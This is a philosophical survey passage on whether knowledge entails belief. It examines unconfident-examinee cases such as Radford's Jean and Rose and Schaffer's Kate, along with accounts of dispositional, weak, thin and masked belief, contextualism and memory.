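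The remaining suggestion, that she is irrational in a way that makes her lose the knowledge, is not very convincing. A minute's panic at the end of an exam is not a sign of a deeper fault, and she answered the other questions well. Ambardekar allows that a person can be overcautious about one subject without losing knowledge of it, so long as the caution does not affect everything they think about, so it would be odd to say that a minute's panic takes her knowledge away.

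A critic might say instead that Kate lacks knowledge because, for that minute, she cannot tell the date from one she has made up. On this view, she stopped knowing the date when the teacher spoke and will know it again when she calms down, without looking anything up. We do not normally think that people lose and regain knowledge so easily. She still knows the date when she is asleep, for example, though the critic can answer that sleep, unlike panic, does not make her doubt it.

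### Saraswati's caution

Ambardekar thinks that Radford was right to look for a case of knowledge without belief but wrong to rely on doubt. He offers a new examinee, Saraswati, who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones. Her textbooks do not give the year of Elizabeth's death, but one says that Elizabeth died in the year that the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another implies that Samuel de Champlain sailed there in 1603. Saraswati also remembers that a statue of Champlain in Quebec is engraved with "Père", French for "father". She sees that if Champlain was the Father of New France, then Elizabeth died in 1603. But she suspends judgement about whether he was, and therefore about the date. With a minute left, she writes "1603", because she is more confident in it than not. She believes both points only after the exam, when she finds twelve books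 in a library that confirm them.

Ambardekar stipulates that Saraswati's evidence in the exam is only just enough for knowledge. Saraswati does not think that 1603 is wrong, and she has found nothing against it, so she seems to have no defeater. She suspends judgement because she can see how slight her evidence is, so she does not seem irrational either. If she knows the date, she escapes the dilemma.

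It is doubtful that Saraswati knows the date. If someone's evidence is good enough for knowledge, matching belief to that evidence seems to require at least a modest belief, not suspended judgement. The word on the statue is rather weak evidence about whom historians call the Father of New France. Saraswati also works out the date from the premise that Champlain was the Father of New France, and she has suspended judgement about that premise. If she does not know the premise, it is hard to see how she could learn the date by reasoning from it. So we can count her as knowing the date without believing it only if we already count her as knowing the premise without believing it. Someone who sides with Lehrer will say that she learned both facts in the library.

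## The view that the examinee knows and also believes

Someone who finds it obvious that Kate knows the date can still defend the entailment thesis by arguing that she believes it too. Rose and Schaffer found only two philosophers in the early debate who argued this way, L. J. Cohen in 1966 and Armstrong in 1969, and neither relied on the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief.

### Long-term signs and conflicting beliefs

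Cohen thought that people deny the examinee's belief because they consider the examinee's behaviour over too short a period. Signs of belief can be short-term, in what someone does at the moment, or long-term, in what they do over a longer period. A man who cannot think of his phone number when a shop assistant asks for it shows no short-term sign of believing that it ends in 42. But he gave the number correctly yesterday and will do so again tomorrow. It would be odd to say that he stopped believing it ended in 42 when he was asked and started believing it again afterwards.

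Kate is much like this man. But Cohen was replying to Radford, so his examinee was Jean, and the long-term signs do not clearly show that Jean believes the date. For all we know, he has not mentioned it since he left school, and he starts by denying that he knows any English history. Perhaps he would say "1603" whenever someone pressed him for an answer, but his refusal to stand by it would also be a long-term pattern in his behaviour.

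Armstrong suggested that the examinee may have two conflicting beliefs. Jean would believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not, and people who notice the second belief would wrongly conclude that he lacks the first. The Encyclopedia.com article *Knowledge and Belief* explains this mistake with the example of a woman who hears from wholly reliable witnesses that her husband has died in an accident, but cannot bring herself to believe it. We can say that she believes both that he is dead and that he is not, but she cannot both believe that he is dead and not believe it. So even if Jean believes that 1603 is wrong, he may also believe that it is right.

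We would still need some reason to think he has both beliefs. If the widow arranged a funeral in the morning and laid the table for two in the evening, each belief would explain something the other could not. In Jean's case, the belief that Elizabeth died in 1603 would explain only why he says "1603" when Tom presses him. It is also simpler to say that 1603 is his best guess and that he thinks it is probably wrong. These are compatible, just as someone can bet on the favourite in a race with twenty horses and still think it will probably lose.

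Armstrong's suggestion fits Kate even less well. She cannot tell whether 1603 is the right year, but she does not seem to have concluded that it is wrong.

### Belief without awareness

On either proposal, Jean believes the date without being aware that he does. Augusto (2010), in *Accommodating unconscious beliefs*, argues that most beliefs are like this. A woman may pick up her umbrella on the way out without thinking, but she does so because she believes it is raining. Augusto holds that a belief lies behind everything we do, except perhaps reflexes. If we are disposed to act in a certain way but have no matching conscious thought, the belief is unconscious. He extends this to people with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognise faces but whose skin may still react to certain ones. He considers the hypothesis that an unconscious belief accompanies this reaction.

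Augusto thinks Radford misunderstood what belief is. Jean's opinion that he does not know the date is a belief, and Augusto thinks the attitude that leads Jean to choose 1603 anyway is also a belief.

This makes it too easy to believe things. A man who had never studied history might also answer 1603, and that would not make him believe Elizabeth died then. Augusto could say that a different belief explains this man's answer, perhaps that he has to say something. But Jean has that belief too, and it explains why he answers but not why he says 1603 rather than 1605.

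Radford could explain this without mentioning belief. In 1990 he described remembering as being able to give the right answers, and giving them, because one once learned them and they "stuck". If the date stuck, we know why Jean says it. Someone who adds that Jean unconsciously believes it should be able to name something else the belief would lead him to do. We can easily do this for the woman with the umbrella, who will probably also bring in the washing and will agree if a neighbour says it is raining.

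### Rose and Schaffer's argument

Rose and Schaffer argue that because people know arithmetic even in their sleep, the entailment thesis can only be about dispositional belief. They think philosophers easily lose sight of the difference between dispositional and occurrent belief, and give an example from another debate. Infinitists hold that a belief needs a reason, which needs a further reason, and so on without end. From Aristotle onwards, critics objected that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. In 1999 Peter Klein replied that this is true only of occurrent beliefs. Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, but a person may be ready to agree that two is greater than one, that three is greater than one, and so on for every larger number.

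In their view, people who deny that Kate believes the date make a similar mistake by relying on her blank mind and her feeling that she is guessing. A dispositional belief does not feel like anything, so she could have one and still feel as she does.

They then give three reasons for thinking that Kate does believe the answer. First, the information is still in her memory, since a minute of panic is unlikely to have erased it. Second, the information seems to guide what she writes. It is no accident that she writes "1603", so the memory must be affecting her even though she cannot tell. Ambardekar describes this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we suppose that Kate has the belief because nothing else explains so well how she gets the answer right.

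Their third reason comes from their reply to an objection. If Kate were disposed to endorse the date, we would expect her to endorse it when she considered the question, but she considered it and endorsed nothing. Until the early 1990s, many philosophers would have thought this showed that she had no such disposition, because they took a disposition to consist in what would happen in the right circumstances. On that view, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. But in 1992 Mark Johnston pointed out that a fragile glass may survive a blow because it is carefully packed. The packing masks the glass's fragility without reducing it.

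Rose and Schaffer say that panic masks Kate's belief in the same way. Whatever makes a calm student ready to endorse the date is still present in Kate, and the panic blocks only the route from her memory to her consciousness. This is their third reason for crediting her with the belief. They also tested their account with surveys.

Rose and Schaffer give the same explanation of Jamie, another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's characters. Jamie has been watching a horror film in which aliens hatch from eggs laid in taps. She tells her friend Susan that the film is unrealistic but frightening. When Susan goes to pour a glass of water, Jamie shouts "No! Don't do it!" before she has time to think. They hold that Jamie believed all along that only water would come out, and that her fright briefly masked the belief.

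Masking explains how Kate could believe the date and still fail to endorse it, but it does not show that she believes it. A steel cup in the same packing would also survive the blow, and nobody would conclude that it was fragile. We call the glass fragile because we know what happens to glasses like it without packing. The comparable evidence that Kate believes the date is that she recited it a few hours earlier and will probably recall it when she is calm.

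The two cases also differ in that the packing is outside the glass, while the panic is inside Kate. If a glass became tough all the way through whenever someone struck it, and then went back to normal, we might well say that it briefly stopped being fragile. A critic could say that panic likewise changes Kate, so that she briefly stops believing. Rose and Schaffer have to treat her panic as separate from her belief, even though both are states of her mind. That seems reasonable, because her panic is about the clock and would presumably have made it hard for her to recall the date of any other event too.

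### Four variations on the case

Rose and Schaffer imagine that Kate recovers quickly. Suppose that an hour later, on the bus home, she thinks "Of course, it was 1603" without having looked it up or been told. Someone who says she did not believe it during the exam must say she regained the belief on the bus without learning anything. It is more natural to say that she believed it throughout but panic kept her from using the belief.

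Now suppose that for the rest of her life, Kate panics and her mind goes blank whenever she thinks about the date, though she writes "1603" if she has to guess. A glass that is never unpacked is still fragile, so Rose and Schaffer could say that Kate still believes the date is 1603. Cohen would find this harder to say, because after the exam he could point to few long-term signs of belief.

Much depends on why the panic is permanent. If a sedative would let Kate recall the date, we can still say that something is blocking the belief. If nothing would ever let her recall it, it is hard to see how the date is available to her mind. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's blog post *problematizing b condition on knowledge* (2013) suggests that someone who can't retrieve a fact in any possible context no longer knows it. In that case, Kate would lose her knowledge along with her belief, and she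 would not be a counterexample to the entailment thesis. But this Kate has not lost the ability entirely, because she can still write down the right year. If that is enough for knowledge, she is a better counterexample than the original Kate.

In another variation, Kate cannot produce the date but can pick it from a list containing 1558, 1587, 1603 and 1625. If she sees 1603 and thinks "That's the one", the list has simply reminded her, and many of our beliefs need a reminder now and then. Her position is different if she recognises nothing and only leans slightly towards 1603. She could have picked it at random, with a one in four chance of being right, or because the number looked familiar. We could check for familiarity by asking her to pick the date of Mary, Queen of Scots' execution from the same list. If she says 1603 again, she may remember the number but not what happened that year.

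Suppose she picks 1587 for Mary and then chooses correctly for ten other events from her revision, each time from four dates. The odds against doing this by luck are about a million to one, so she has clearly retained something. But if she still has no sense of being right, however calm she is and however long she thinks, there is nothing we could call a mask. Her memory of the dates is just weak, in the same way that a thick tumbler that breaks only one time in ten when dropped is just not very fragile, rather than a delicate glass with packing round it.

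Jean disowns his answer even when he is calm. The only thing that could be masking a readiness to endorse the date is that he has forgotten his history lessons, but forgetting them does not mask such a readiness. He considers whether 1603 is right and decides, sensibly enough given what he remembers, that it probably is not. He accepts the date when Tom tells him it is right, but Tom has given him new evidence by telling him.

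It would be more revealing if Tom told Jean only that Jean had studied English history at school. Jean might reply, "Yes, of course, 1603! We had it on a chart on the wall." That would be some reason to say he had believed it all along. But he might instead reason that a year that comes to mind so readily is probably one he was taught. He would then be forming a belief based on what Tom had told him, and we could not infer that he already had it.

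We can therefore plausibly call a belief masked if something separate from it holds it back, and if the person would endorse it once this obstacle was gone, without any new evidence. Kate meets these conditions if her panic passes, or would pass with a sedative, but Jean seems to meet neither condition. Rose and Schaffer do not apply the idea to Juliet, the professor who is prejudiced against student athletes. They say her standing beliefs are in lasting conflict, and they find it unclear what to say about her.

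But they treat Jean's case as an earlier form of Kate's, and two of their reasons do apply to him. He has presumably retained the date, and it leads him to the right answer. If this is enough for dispositional belief, he believes the date, and we don't need to look for a mask.

### Whether stored information is enough

Schwitzgebel doubts that having information "available to the mind", as Rose and Schaffer put it, is enough for belief. In his 2013 post, he describes their idea as one of several recent proposals for a condition weaker than full belief. He agrees that a fact must register with a person in some way for them to know it, but he thinks they must normally also live as if it were true to believe it. We require less than that when we credit people with knowledge, especially if we want to hold them responsible for ignoring something they could have acted on. For example, Ben's passenger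 could fairly say "You knew about this!" on seeing the closed bridge ahead.

The post also mentions a student from a follow-up study, a religious fundamentalist who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but gets excellent marks in astronomy. She has stored the information that the Earth goes round the Sun, and she uses it in her answers more reliably than Kate uses the date. Yet she rejects it, and not because of panic. It is much more natural to say she has learned what her teachers want her to write than to say she believes it.

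Rose and Schaffer could answer that the information has to be available for *endorsement*. The student can recall what her textbook says about the Earth, but she is not ready to endorse it. Kate would be ready to endorse the date if she were not panicking. This is a good answer, but it also excludes Jean, who is no readier to endorse the date than the student is to endorse her textbook. Someone who gives this answer can still defend the entailment thesis if they agree with Rose and Schaffer that Kate knows and believes, and with Lehrer that Jean does neither. But they would need Lehrer's arguments, or better ones, to show that Jean does not know.

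The idea of being available for endorsement has another difficulty. Rose and Schaffer say that a normal adult knows, and so dispositionally believes, many simple truths of arithmetic that she has never considered. For example, she would agree at once that 306 and 2 make 308. But before anyone asked, she may have had only a disposition to believe this, which the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished from dispositional belief in 1994. A dispositional belief is like a number saved on a computer, while a disposition to believe is like a number the computer could quickly calculate.

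If something can be available for endorsement before it is believed, Kate could have the date available and not yet believe it. Her history makes this unlikely, because she formed the belief when she revised, and on the bus she recalls the date without having to work it out. If she never recalled it, and only reasoned once calm that a year she wrote down after so much revision was probably right, she would be forming a new belief about the date, whether or not she still had the old one.

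Jean presumably believed the date when he was at school. If he does not believe it now, there may be no good answer to when he stopped. As he forgot his lessons, he would have become less and less ready to rely on the date, until he would say it only if someone pressed him. Nothing in that gradual change has to mark when his belief ended.

### Between believing and not believing

We should expect this on Schwitzgebel's account of belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he compares beliefs with personality traits. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to draw various conclusions, such as that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. We could not list all the dispositions we associate with this belief, just as we could not list everything a smart person is disposed to do. To have the belief is to fit the usual pattern of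 dispositions well enough, and a person can fit it in some ways but not others.

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, applies this to someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they were not. It is not quite right to say that she believes it or that she fails to believe it. A later version of the paper quotes Ryle's description of a man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He says so without hesitation, to himself and to others, and agrees with anyone else who says it. Kate does not say without hesitation, even to herself, that Elizabeth died in 1603, which is partly why Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that she is an in-between case.

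But Rose and Schaffer's point about the glass applies to these dispositions too. A sociable woman with laryngitis may say nothing all evening and still be sociable. In the same way, Kate may keep all the dispositions that go with believing the date while panic stops her from showing them. She would then count as believing it even on Schwitzgebel's account. To place her in between, he would have to say that the panic removes some of these dispositions. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that she may lack the tendency only briefly, and a minute is a very short time to lose and regain something like a personality trait. The in-between verdict suits Jean better, since he is willing to offer 1603 as an answer but would not rely on it whatever his mood.

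Some philosophers, including Moore and Botterill (2023) in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the comparison with personality traits. One alternative is to think of a belief as something stored in the mind that causes a person to act and think in the usual ways. Rose and Schaffer use this kind of picture when they say that Kate has the date in her "belief box", although they add that their argument does not depend on it. On this picture, the date is either in Jean's belief box or not, and his correct answer suggests that it is.

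However, people also store many things they do not believe. Many readers remember that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that any such man lived there. So we need to know what makes a stored item a belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs typically guide what we do, and we treat them as settled when we reason. Jean does not use the date in these ways, apart from giving it as an answer. So even if the date is in his memory, we still have to decide how much use he must be ready to make of it to count as believing it.

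### Saraswati and the limits of masking

Ambardekar designed his examinee, Saraswati, partly as a reply to Rose and Schaffer. She writes "1603" after working it out from clues about Champlain, though she suspends judgement about the answer. Unlike Kate, she has no memory of the year to draw on. Her answer can also be explained without an unconscious belief, because she has just consciously reasoned her way to it.

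Ambardekar considers the objection that the examinee's conscious reasoning might itself express a dispositional belief. He replies that giving the answer when forced to choose would then be enough for belief, and that this ignores the evidence against her believing it. She does not assent to the date in her own mind, and she might refuse to bet on it or to tell her friends after the exam that it was right. Ambardekar accepts that on Schwitzgebel's account she does not entirely lack the belief, but he thinks she falls short of full belief, which is all he needs.

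Rose and Schaffer might suggest that Saraswati's caution masks a belief, as Kate's panic does. Ambardekar offers two explanations of her caution. She may simply be a careful thinker who believes things only as far as the evidence supports them, in which case her caution no more masks a belief than Jean's doubt does. Or she may be so passionate about history that she accepts a historical claim only if the evidence for it is overwhelming. This quirk sounds more like something that could mask a belief.

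Even so, Audi's distinction suggests that Saraswati's caution does not mask a belief. Panic prevents Kate from bringing to mind a belief that she formed while revising, whereas caution prevents Saraswati from forming one. Saraswati first puts the clues together during the exam, considers whether to accept the conclusion, and decides not to. If someone asked her again on the bus home, when she was calm, she would still decline to say that Elizabeth died in 1603. She changes her mind only in the library, after twelve books have given her new evidence.

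A defender of the entailment thesis could argue that the examinee does not know the date during the exam, and there are good reasons to doubt that she does. If they grant that she knows it, they have to find a sense in which she believes it. The most promising suggestion is that she is more confident that Elizabeth died in 1603 than that she did not, which we cannot say of Jean. But if that is enough for belief, the examinee both believes that Elizabeth died in 1603 and suspends judgement about it. Many philosophers will find this contradictory, because they think of suspending judgement as a way of not believing.

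## Weaker notions of belief and verdicts that shift with context

Some philosophers think that a person can believe something with much less confidence than Saraswati has in her answer. If they are right, Kate may believe her answer in the ordinary sense, and we need not look for a belief that her panic is masking.

### Belief as a best guess

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something, in the everyday sense, takes less evidence than asserting it. On their view, a person can believe something with relatively little confidence in it, but asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. For example, "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is a sensible remark, whereas "It will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is not.

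Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that thinking something requires no minimum level of confidence. Suppose one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 others hold one each. If asked who you think will win, you can reasonably name the person with 48 tickets, although that person will probably lose. The same is true if the favourite holds only ten of a thousand tickets and 990 others hold one each. Holguín does not insist that thinking is the same as believing, but he finds the evidence for it strong. It is hard to make sense of someone who says "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is", while it is easy to understand "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I'm sure it is".

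On this view, what people think depends on which question they are answering. Suppose Kate gives 1603 a credence of 0.2 and gives 0.1 to each of eight other years, six of them in the 1590s and two in the 1600s. If the question is which year Elizabeth died, Kate's best guess is 1603. If the question is which decade, her best guess is the 1590s, which she gives a total credence of 0.6. If the question is whether Elizabeth died in 1603, her best guess is that she didn't.

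In the simplest version of the theory, a person may reasonably think whatever follows from their best guess and what they are already sure of. So Kate may think that Elizabeth died in 1603 when the question is about the year, and that she died in the 1590s when it is about the decade. Holguín gives a similar example about James Bond, who has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of three German cities. "London" is a good answer to "Which city do you think he's in?" and "Germany" is a good answer to "Which country?" Holguín admits that giving both answers in a row would sound very odd.

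If belief requires a credence above 0.5, as many philosophers assume, Kate does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, whichever question we ask. Some of them would add that she believes Elizabeth did not die that year, because her credence in that is 0.8.

Whether an answer is Kate's best guess also depends on how confident she is in the alternatives. Suppose she sees "1605" on the next desk and reconsiders, so that her credence rises to 0.3 in 1603 and to 0.4 in 1605. She is now more confident in 1603, the right answer, but it is no longer her best guess. If she believed it before, she would be irrational to go on believing it.

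Holguín denies that having a best guess is enough for belief. Suppose four horses have chances of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 of winning a race. Someone who knows this may say that she thinks the first horse will win, or that one of the first two will, or that she has no idea. She should not say that she thinks it will be the first or the third but has no view about which, because she would be passing over the second horse for a worse one. Two people with the same credences can therefore think different things. Holguín concludes that when we are not sure, what we think is a matter of which answer we choose, although we may choose it without noticing.

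So a credence of 0.2 allows Kate to believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, but does not settle whether she does. If a friend asked her for the year, she could say "1603, I think" or "I've no idea", and either reply would be reasonable given her credences. When she tells herself that she will just have to guess, she sounds closer to the second. But she then writes "1603", and Holguín compares choosing what to think with calling heads or tails, so perhaps writing that answer counts as choosing to think it.

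If so, Kate may have formed her belief only when she decided to write the answer. Suppose the teacher had collected the papers a moment earlier, while the space was still blank. Kate would not have chosen a year, even though what she had learned was still in her memory. On the view that knowledge is a capacity, she would have known the date anyway, so this would still be a case of knowledge without belief.

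### What so weak a belief can do

Suppose Kate does choose 1603, and so believes it in this sense. Holguín accepts that little follows from this. If you know that a horse has a 10% chance of winning, you may think that it will win, but you should not announce that it will, bet on it at even money or make plans that depend on it. He says that if thinking is believing, then just about every existing theory of belief is false, unless philosophers have been describing some other attitude, such as being sure.

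This matters for the arguments for the entailment thesis. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri pointed out that "You don't believe that" is a fair complaint about an assertion. If Kate said that Elizabeth died in 1603 and didn't mention that she was guessing, a friend who knew her state of mind could fairly make this complaint. But if a best guess is enough for belief, Kate does believe it and the complaint is false. So their argument supports a connection between knowledge and some stronger kind of belief, which Kate seems to lack.

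Weak belief also does little to explain why knowledge is valuable. A man who has never studied history, but who finds 1603 slightly more likely than any other year, can believe in this sense that the answer is 1603, just as Kate does. The entailment thesis would be true of Kate, but only because the standard for belief was set so low.

Belief may not always be this weak. In one of their tests for weakness, Hawthorne and colleagues observe that "I don't believe it will rain" normally conveys that the speaker believes it won't, which would be surprising if "believe" meant something like "be certain". Clarke replies in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that other everyday expressions for belief fail such tests. If he is right, people have both weak and strong ways of talking about belief, and anyone who says that knowledge entails belief should say which kind they mean.

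The point about "I don't believe" is useful in any case, because we may take "Kate doesn't believe that Elizabeth died in 1603" to mean that Kate thinks Elizabeth died in some other year. Kate would not describe herself that way. It is clearer to say that she has no settled view, and to ask whether someone can know something without having a settled view about it.

### Thin and thick belief

In 2015, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri proposed a different distinction, between thin and thick belief. A person thinly believes something when they represent it as true and store it as information. They can do this without liking it, saying it aloud or acting on it. Thick belief requires something more, such as emotional commitment or a readiness to stand up for the claim. They argued that knowledge requires only thin belief.

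Kate has the date stored from her revision, so she appears to believe it thinly. While she panics, she does not believe it thickly, because she will not endorse it even to herself. If one person denies that she believes the date and another says that she must believe it because she knows it, the first may mean thick belief and the second thin belief, in which case they do not really disagree.

A thin belief differs from a best guess. If Kate's panic had made her prefer 1605, her best guess would have been wrong, but she could still have had 1603 stored from her revision. The man who never studied history has a best guess but nothing stored. Thin belief therefore separates Kate from someone who is merely lucky better than a best guess does, so a defender of the entailment thesis has good reason to prefer it.

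A person can store a claim without representing it as true. Jean seems to have stored the date, but if anything he regards it as false. If storage is enough for thin belief, Jean has a thin belief, but then it is hard to explain why people don't thinly believe every claim they remember but reject. If thin belief also requires taking the claim to be true, Jean lacks it, and Radford can still use him as a counterexample. Kate more plausibly regards the date as true, but only if we interpret her panic as Rose and Schaffer do, so an appeal to thin belief still needs their argument.

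### The History Exam

A newer case suggests that "knows" may be as flexible as "believes". In *Knowledge by Constraint* (Holguín 2021), two students, Peggy and Pete, memorise answer sheets they bought from a teaching assistant, Roger. Just before the exam, Roger tells them that one of the sheets is for the wrong exam, but he can't say which. The sheets give different answers to every question. The first question is when the Berlin Wall fell, with four options. Peggy's sheet gives 1989 and Pete's gives 1991.

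Peggy might naturally think "If my sheet is good, I know the answer" or "One of us knows the answer, and I hope it's me." If Roger discovers that her sheet is the good one, he can say "Peggy knows the answer." But her credence that the answer is 1989 is only 0.5, and she would not assert that it was right or be surprised to learn that it was wrong. She appears to know the answer without being in a position to believe it justifiably, and perhaps without believing it at all.

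Peggy's credence that her answer is right can be far lower. Holguín imagines a thousand students, each with a different sheet, only one of which is good, and a question with a thousand possible answers. Her credence is now 0.001. Yet if hers is the good sheet, it still sounds true to say that she knows the answer. She would say the same about herself whether there were two students or a thousand, because what she would say depends only on what follows if her sheet is good.

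In exams, "knows the answer" might just mean "can give the right answer", as Lehrer suspected in Jean's case. Holguín replies that we talk the same way outside exams. If a manager tells two employees different rooms for a meeting, and one room is wrong, either employee can say "I might know where to go." He also doubts that we can separate knowing what the answer is from knowing *that* it is 1989. It sounds less natural to say that Peggy knows that the answer is 1989 than to say that she knows what the answer is, but it sounds contradictory to say that she knows what the answer is and does not know that it is 1989. This is a problem for Lehrer, who separated the two in Jean's case.

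Holguín's own explanation is a form of contextualism, the view that "know" stands for different relations in different conversations. Like Lewis, he explains knowledge in terms of possibilities. We begin with what Peggy knows in the ordinary, more demanding sense. We then add the true answer to a yes-or-no question supplied by the conversation, even if she doesn't know that answer. In this conversation, "Peggy knows that p" is true only if p holds in every possibility these facts leave open.

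Here the question is whether Peggy's sheet is good. She knows, in the ordinary sense, that if it is good, the answer is 1989. The sheet is good, and adding this fact to what she knows leaves only possibilities in which the answer is 1989. Peggy cannot simply say that she knows the answer, because she doesn't know whether her sheet is good, but Roger can say that she knows it once he has found out that the sheet is good. Peggy can still truly say that there is a 50% chance that she knows the answer.

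So far the theory seems to support Radford, but Holguín goes on to bring back a belief condition, on which a person knows something only if they also think it. Without this condition, the theory wrongly predicts that Roger can naturally say "Peggy knows who has the good sheet" if the conversation supplies the question whether the answer is 1989. Peggy knows that if the answer is 1989 then her sheet is the good one, so adding the true answer would leave only possibilities in which she has the good sheet.

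He suggests that what a person thinks follows their best guess. Peggy's credence is one half in 1989 and one sixth in each of the other three answers, so 1989 is her best guess. But she has no best guess about who has the good sheet, since she and Pete are equally likely to have it. This explains why it sounds right to say that she knows the answer but wrong to say that she knows whose sheet is good. If thinking is believing, she also believes the answer, and the case is not a counterexample to the entailment thesis. It is still a counterexample to the claims that knowledge requires a credence above 0.5 and that it requires being in a position to believe with justification.

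The version with a thousand students does not quite fit this repair. With a thousand possible answers, Peggy has a credence of 0.001 in the answer on her sheet and in each of the others, so she has no single best guess. With two thousand, her credence in her own answer is still 0.001, but her credence in each of the others is only about half that, so her own answer is her best guess. Her credence in it can therefore be as low as we like, provided that it is higher than her credence in any other answer.

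### Peggy's doubt and Kate's

Kate's doubt has a different source from Peggy's. Peggy remembers her sheet perfectly but doubts whether it is right, and Roger has given her an excellent reason to. Even after calm reflection, her credence should still be 0.5. Nobody has given Kate a reason like that, and her credence would probably rise a good deal if she reflected calmly.

Another of Holguín's examples falls between Kate's case and Peggy's. Joan and Megan take part in a drug trial. One of them receives a placebo, and the other receives a drug that fills her mind with false memories of the past day. Joan seems to remember eating fish last night. She did eat fish, and she had the placebo, but for all she knows she had the drug. She can say "I might remember what I had for dinner." Like Kate, she doubts a sound memory, but like Peggy, she has been told something that makes her doubt reasonable.

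We could treat Kate in the same way as Peggy, by taking the question to be whether the year that has occurred to her is the one she revised. The true answer is yes, and she presumably knows that if it is the one she revised, it is right. So "Kate knows the date" is true in that conversation, if she also thinks that 1603 is the answer. But this would give Radford less than he wanted. Holguín accepts that there is a sense in which people can know almost any truth, provided that it is their best guess, and he has no general theory of which question is at issue in a given conversation. Radford wanted to say that Jean knows the date and that a lucky guesser doesn't. For that he needs something that Jean has and the guesser lacks, whatever question people are discussing.

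Holguín notes that if we ask whether Peggy *really* knows the answer, it no longer sounds right to say that she does. Many people would still say that Kate really knows the date. It is less obvious that Jean does, since his doubt persists.

### Two thresholds of conviction

Baumann also thinks the verdict depends on what we are asking, but he attributes this mainly to flexibility in what counts as belief. He argues that a weak conviction like the nervous pupil's can be enough for knowledge if the pupil's training and evidence are excellent, just as apples too poor to eat raw can be good enough for a cake if the other ingredients are excellent. We also have different reasons for asking whether someone knows a thing and whether they believe it. We may ask whether a pupil knows something to find out whether he is a reliable informant, and his nerves matter less for that.

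The threshold for knowledge can also be higher than the threshold for belief. Baumann adapts a case about Jones, who has bet heavily on a horse and arrives just after the race. Good evidence persuades him that his horse has lost, but three minutes later a companion's cheerful face is enough to make him doubt it again. In between, Jones believes the horse has lost, but his conviction is too unstable for him to know it.

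Baumann holds that knowledge requires some minimum conviction. This is his reply to the worry that the entailment thesis may seem empty if knowledge requires only whatever conviction it requires. He assumes that neither the threshold for knowledge nor the one for ascribing belief can fall below 0.5, since otherwise we could credit someone with believing something they thought was probably false. This gives the thesis some content, but it also limits the cases in which he can say that Kate knows the date. If her credence in 1603 is 0.6, she may have enough conviction to know the date but too little for us to say that she believes it, while at 0.2 she has too little for either. Anyone who is confident that she knows the date even at 0.2 must reject his version of the thesis too.

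### Whether the case is clear enough

The examinee can be described in so many ways that we may sympathise with Armstrong, who thought the case too unclear to refute a theory of knowledge. Williamson takes a similar view. A philosopher with good general reasons to think that knowing entails believing should not give them up because of a story that competent speakers are unsure how to describe.

How much this reply achieves depends on why they hesitate. Sometimes the story omits a relevant detail, such as whether Jean would say "1603" again next week or whether Kate's credence is 0.2 or 0.6, and adding it can make the case clearer. At other times we know everything relevant about the examinee and hesitate because "believe" has more than one use. More detail won't help then, but saying which use we mean may. If belief is a best guess, a Kate who has settled on 1603 clearly believes it, but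 if belief means being ready to rely on the date without hedging, she clearly doesn't believe it during that last minute.

Holguín shows that even a standard case can look less clear when we talk about it differently. In one of Gettier's examples, Smith infers that the man who will get a promotion has ten coins in his pocket. He is right only because he will get it himself and, unknown to him, has ten coins in his own pocket. Almost all philosophers deny that Smith knows this. But Smith might wonder whether his boss has confused him with Jones, and think "If he has, and I happen to have ten coins in my pocket, then I know how many coins the man who gets the promotion has." If we discarded every case where "knows" can sound right in one setting and wrong in another, we would have to discard Gettier's cases as well.

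Radford answered that his case may be clear after all. Baumann suggests that people who deny that the examinee knows the date are likely to be more hesitant than they would be about someone who got a true belief from tea leaves. He admits that this comparison can support either side, because people who say that the examinee does know are also more hesitant than they would be about an ordinary case of knowledge.

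## Whether remembering the answer is enough for knowing it

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that something from Jean's history lessons has stayed with him and leads him to say "1603". Radford inferred that Jean remembers the date and therefore knows it. His critics reply that a lesson can leave a memory trace, a stored effect of past learning, that is enough to produce a right answer but not enough for knowledge. Rose and Schaffer point out that Radford's argument requires at least a trace. If Kate had nothing stored, nobody could say that she remembers the date, and Radford would have no reason to say that she knows it. Whether a trace is also enough depends partly on what remembering is.

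### Remembering that something is so

Timothy Williamson holds a principle that would support Radford's inference. He calls knowing "the most general factive stative attitude" (quoted in Moon 2013, *Remembering Entails Knowing*). An attitude is factive if people can have it only towards truths, and stative if it is a state they are in rather than something they do. Seeing that it is raining is one such attitude, and remembering that it rained yesterday is another. According to Williamson, anyone who has such an attitude towards a truth knows it. Holguín applies the principle to Joan, the woman in the drug trial, and concludes that she knows what she ate for dinner, since she remembers it.

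But Radford cannot simply rely on this principle. Williamson also thinks that knowing entails believing, and the two claims together imply that people remember only what they believe. A critic can therefore start from Jean's lack of belief and conclude that he does not remember the date. To answer this critic, Radford needs to show that Jean remembers the date without assuming that he knows it.

Moon defends the principle against Sven Bernecker, who thinks people can remember things they do not know or even believe. In one of Bernecker's examples, a man suddenly has the thought that someone kidnapped him when he was a small boy. The thought does not fit with anything else he believes about his past, so he takes it to be imaginary. In fact someone did kidnap him, and Bernecker says the man is remembering this.

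Moon disagrees, and thinks Bernecker's verdict is tempting only because "memory" has several meanings. The man's memory probably did produce the thought, and the information was probably stored there, but he may still not remember that the kidnapping happened. Moon imagines two people who know about the kidnapping and overhear the man telling a friend about the thought. At first they would say that he remembers. When he adds that he must have made it up, it seems right for them to say that he doesn't remember after all. If he had said instead that he believed it had happened, they would have had no reason to change their minds.

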